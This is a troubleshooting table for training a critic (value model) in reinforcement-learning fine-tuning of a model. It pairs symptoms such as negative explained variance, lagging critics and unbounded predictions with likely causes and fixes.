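| Explained variance is near 1 but training is unstable | The target contains the critic's own predictions | Train the critic on final rewards and measure against them |
| Explained variance is below zero early on, as with LiSAO's untrained critic | The critic has had too little training | Train it before the policy moves, or start with group averages |
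| Explained variance falls while the policy improves | The critic is lagging behind the policy | Raise its learning rate or update it more often |
| The critic separates problems but not answers to the same problem | It has learned only difficulty | Keep $\lambda$ at or very near 1, and compare it with a group average |
| Predictions stay flat while success rates from continuations change | Every position learns from the same final reward | Train at a few well-spaced positions, or try a reasoning critic |
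| Predictions fall outside the possible rewards | The critic's output has no limits | Bound the output |
| Advantages keep growing when rewards are nearly perfect | The system rescales advantages in every batch | Use the raw advantages |
| Reward collapses although the critic predicts real rewards well | The fault may lie in the policy update or the reward | Check the limits on policy changes and read some answers |
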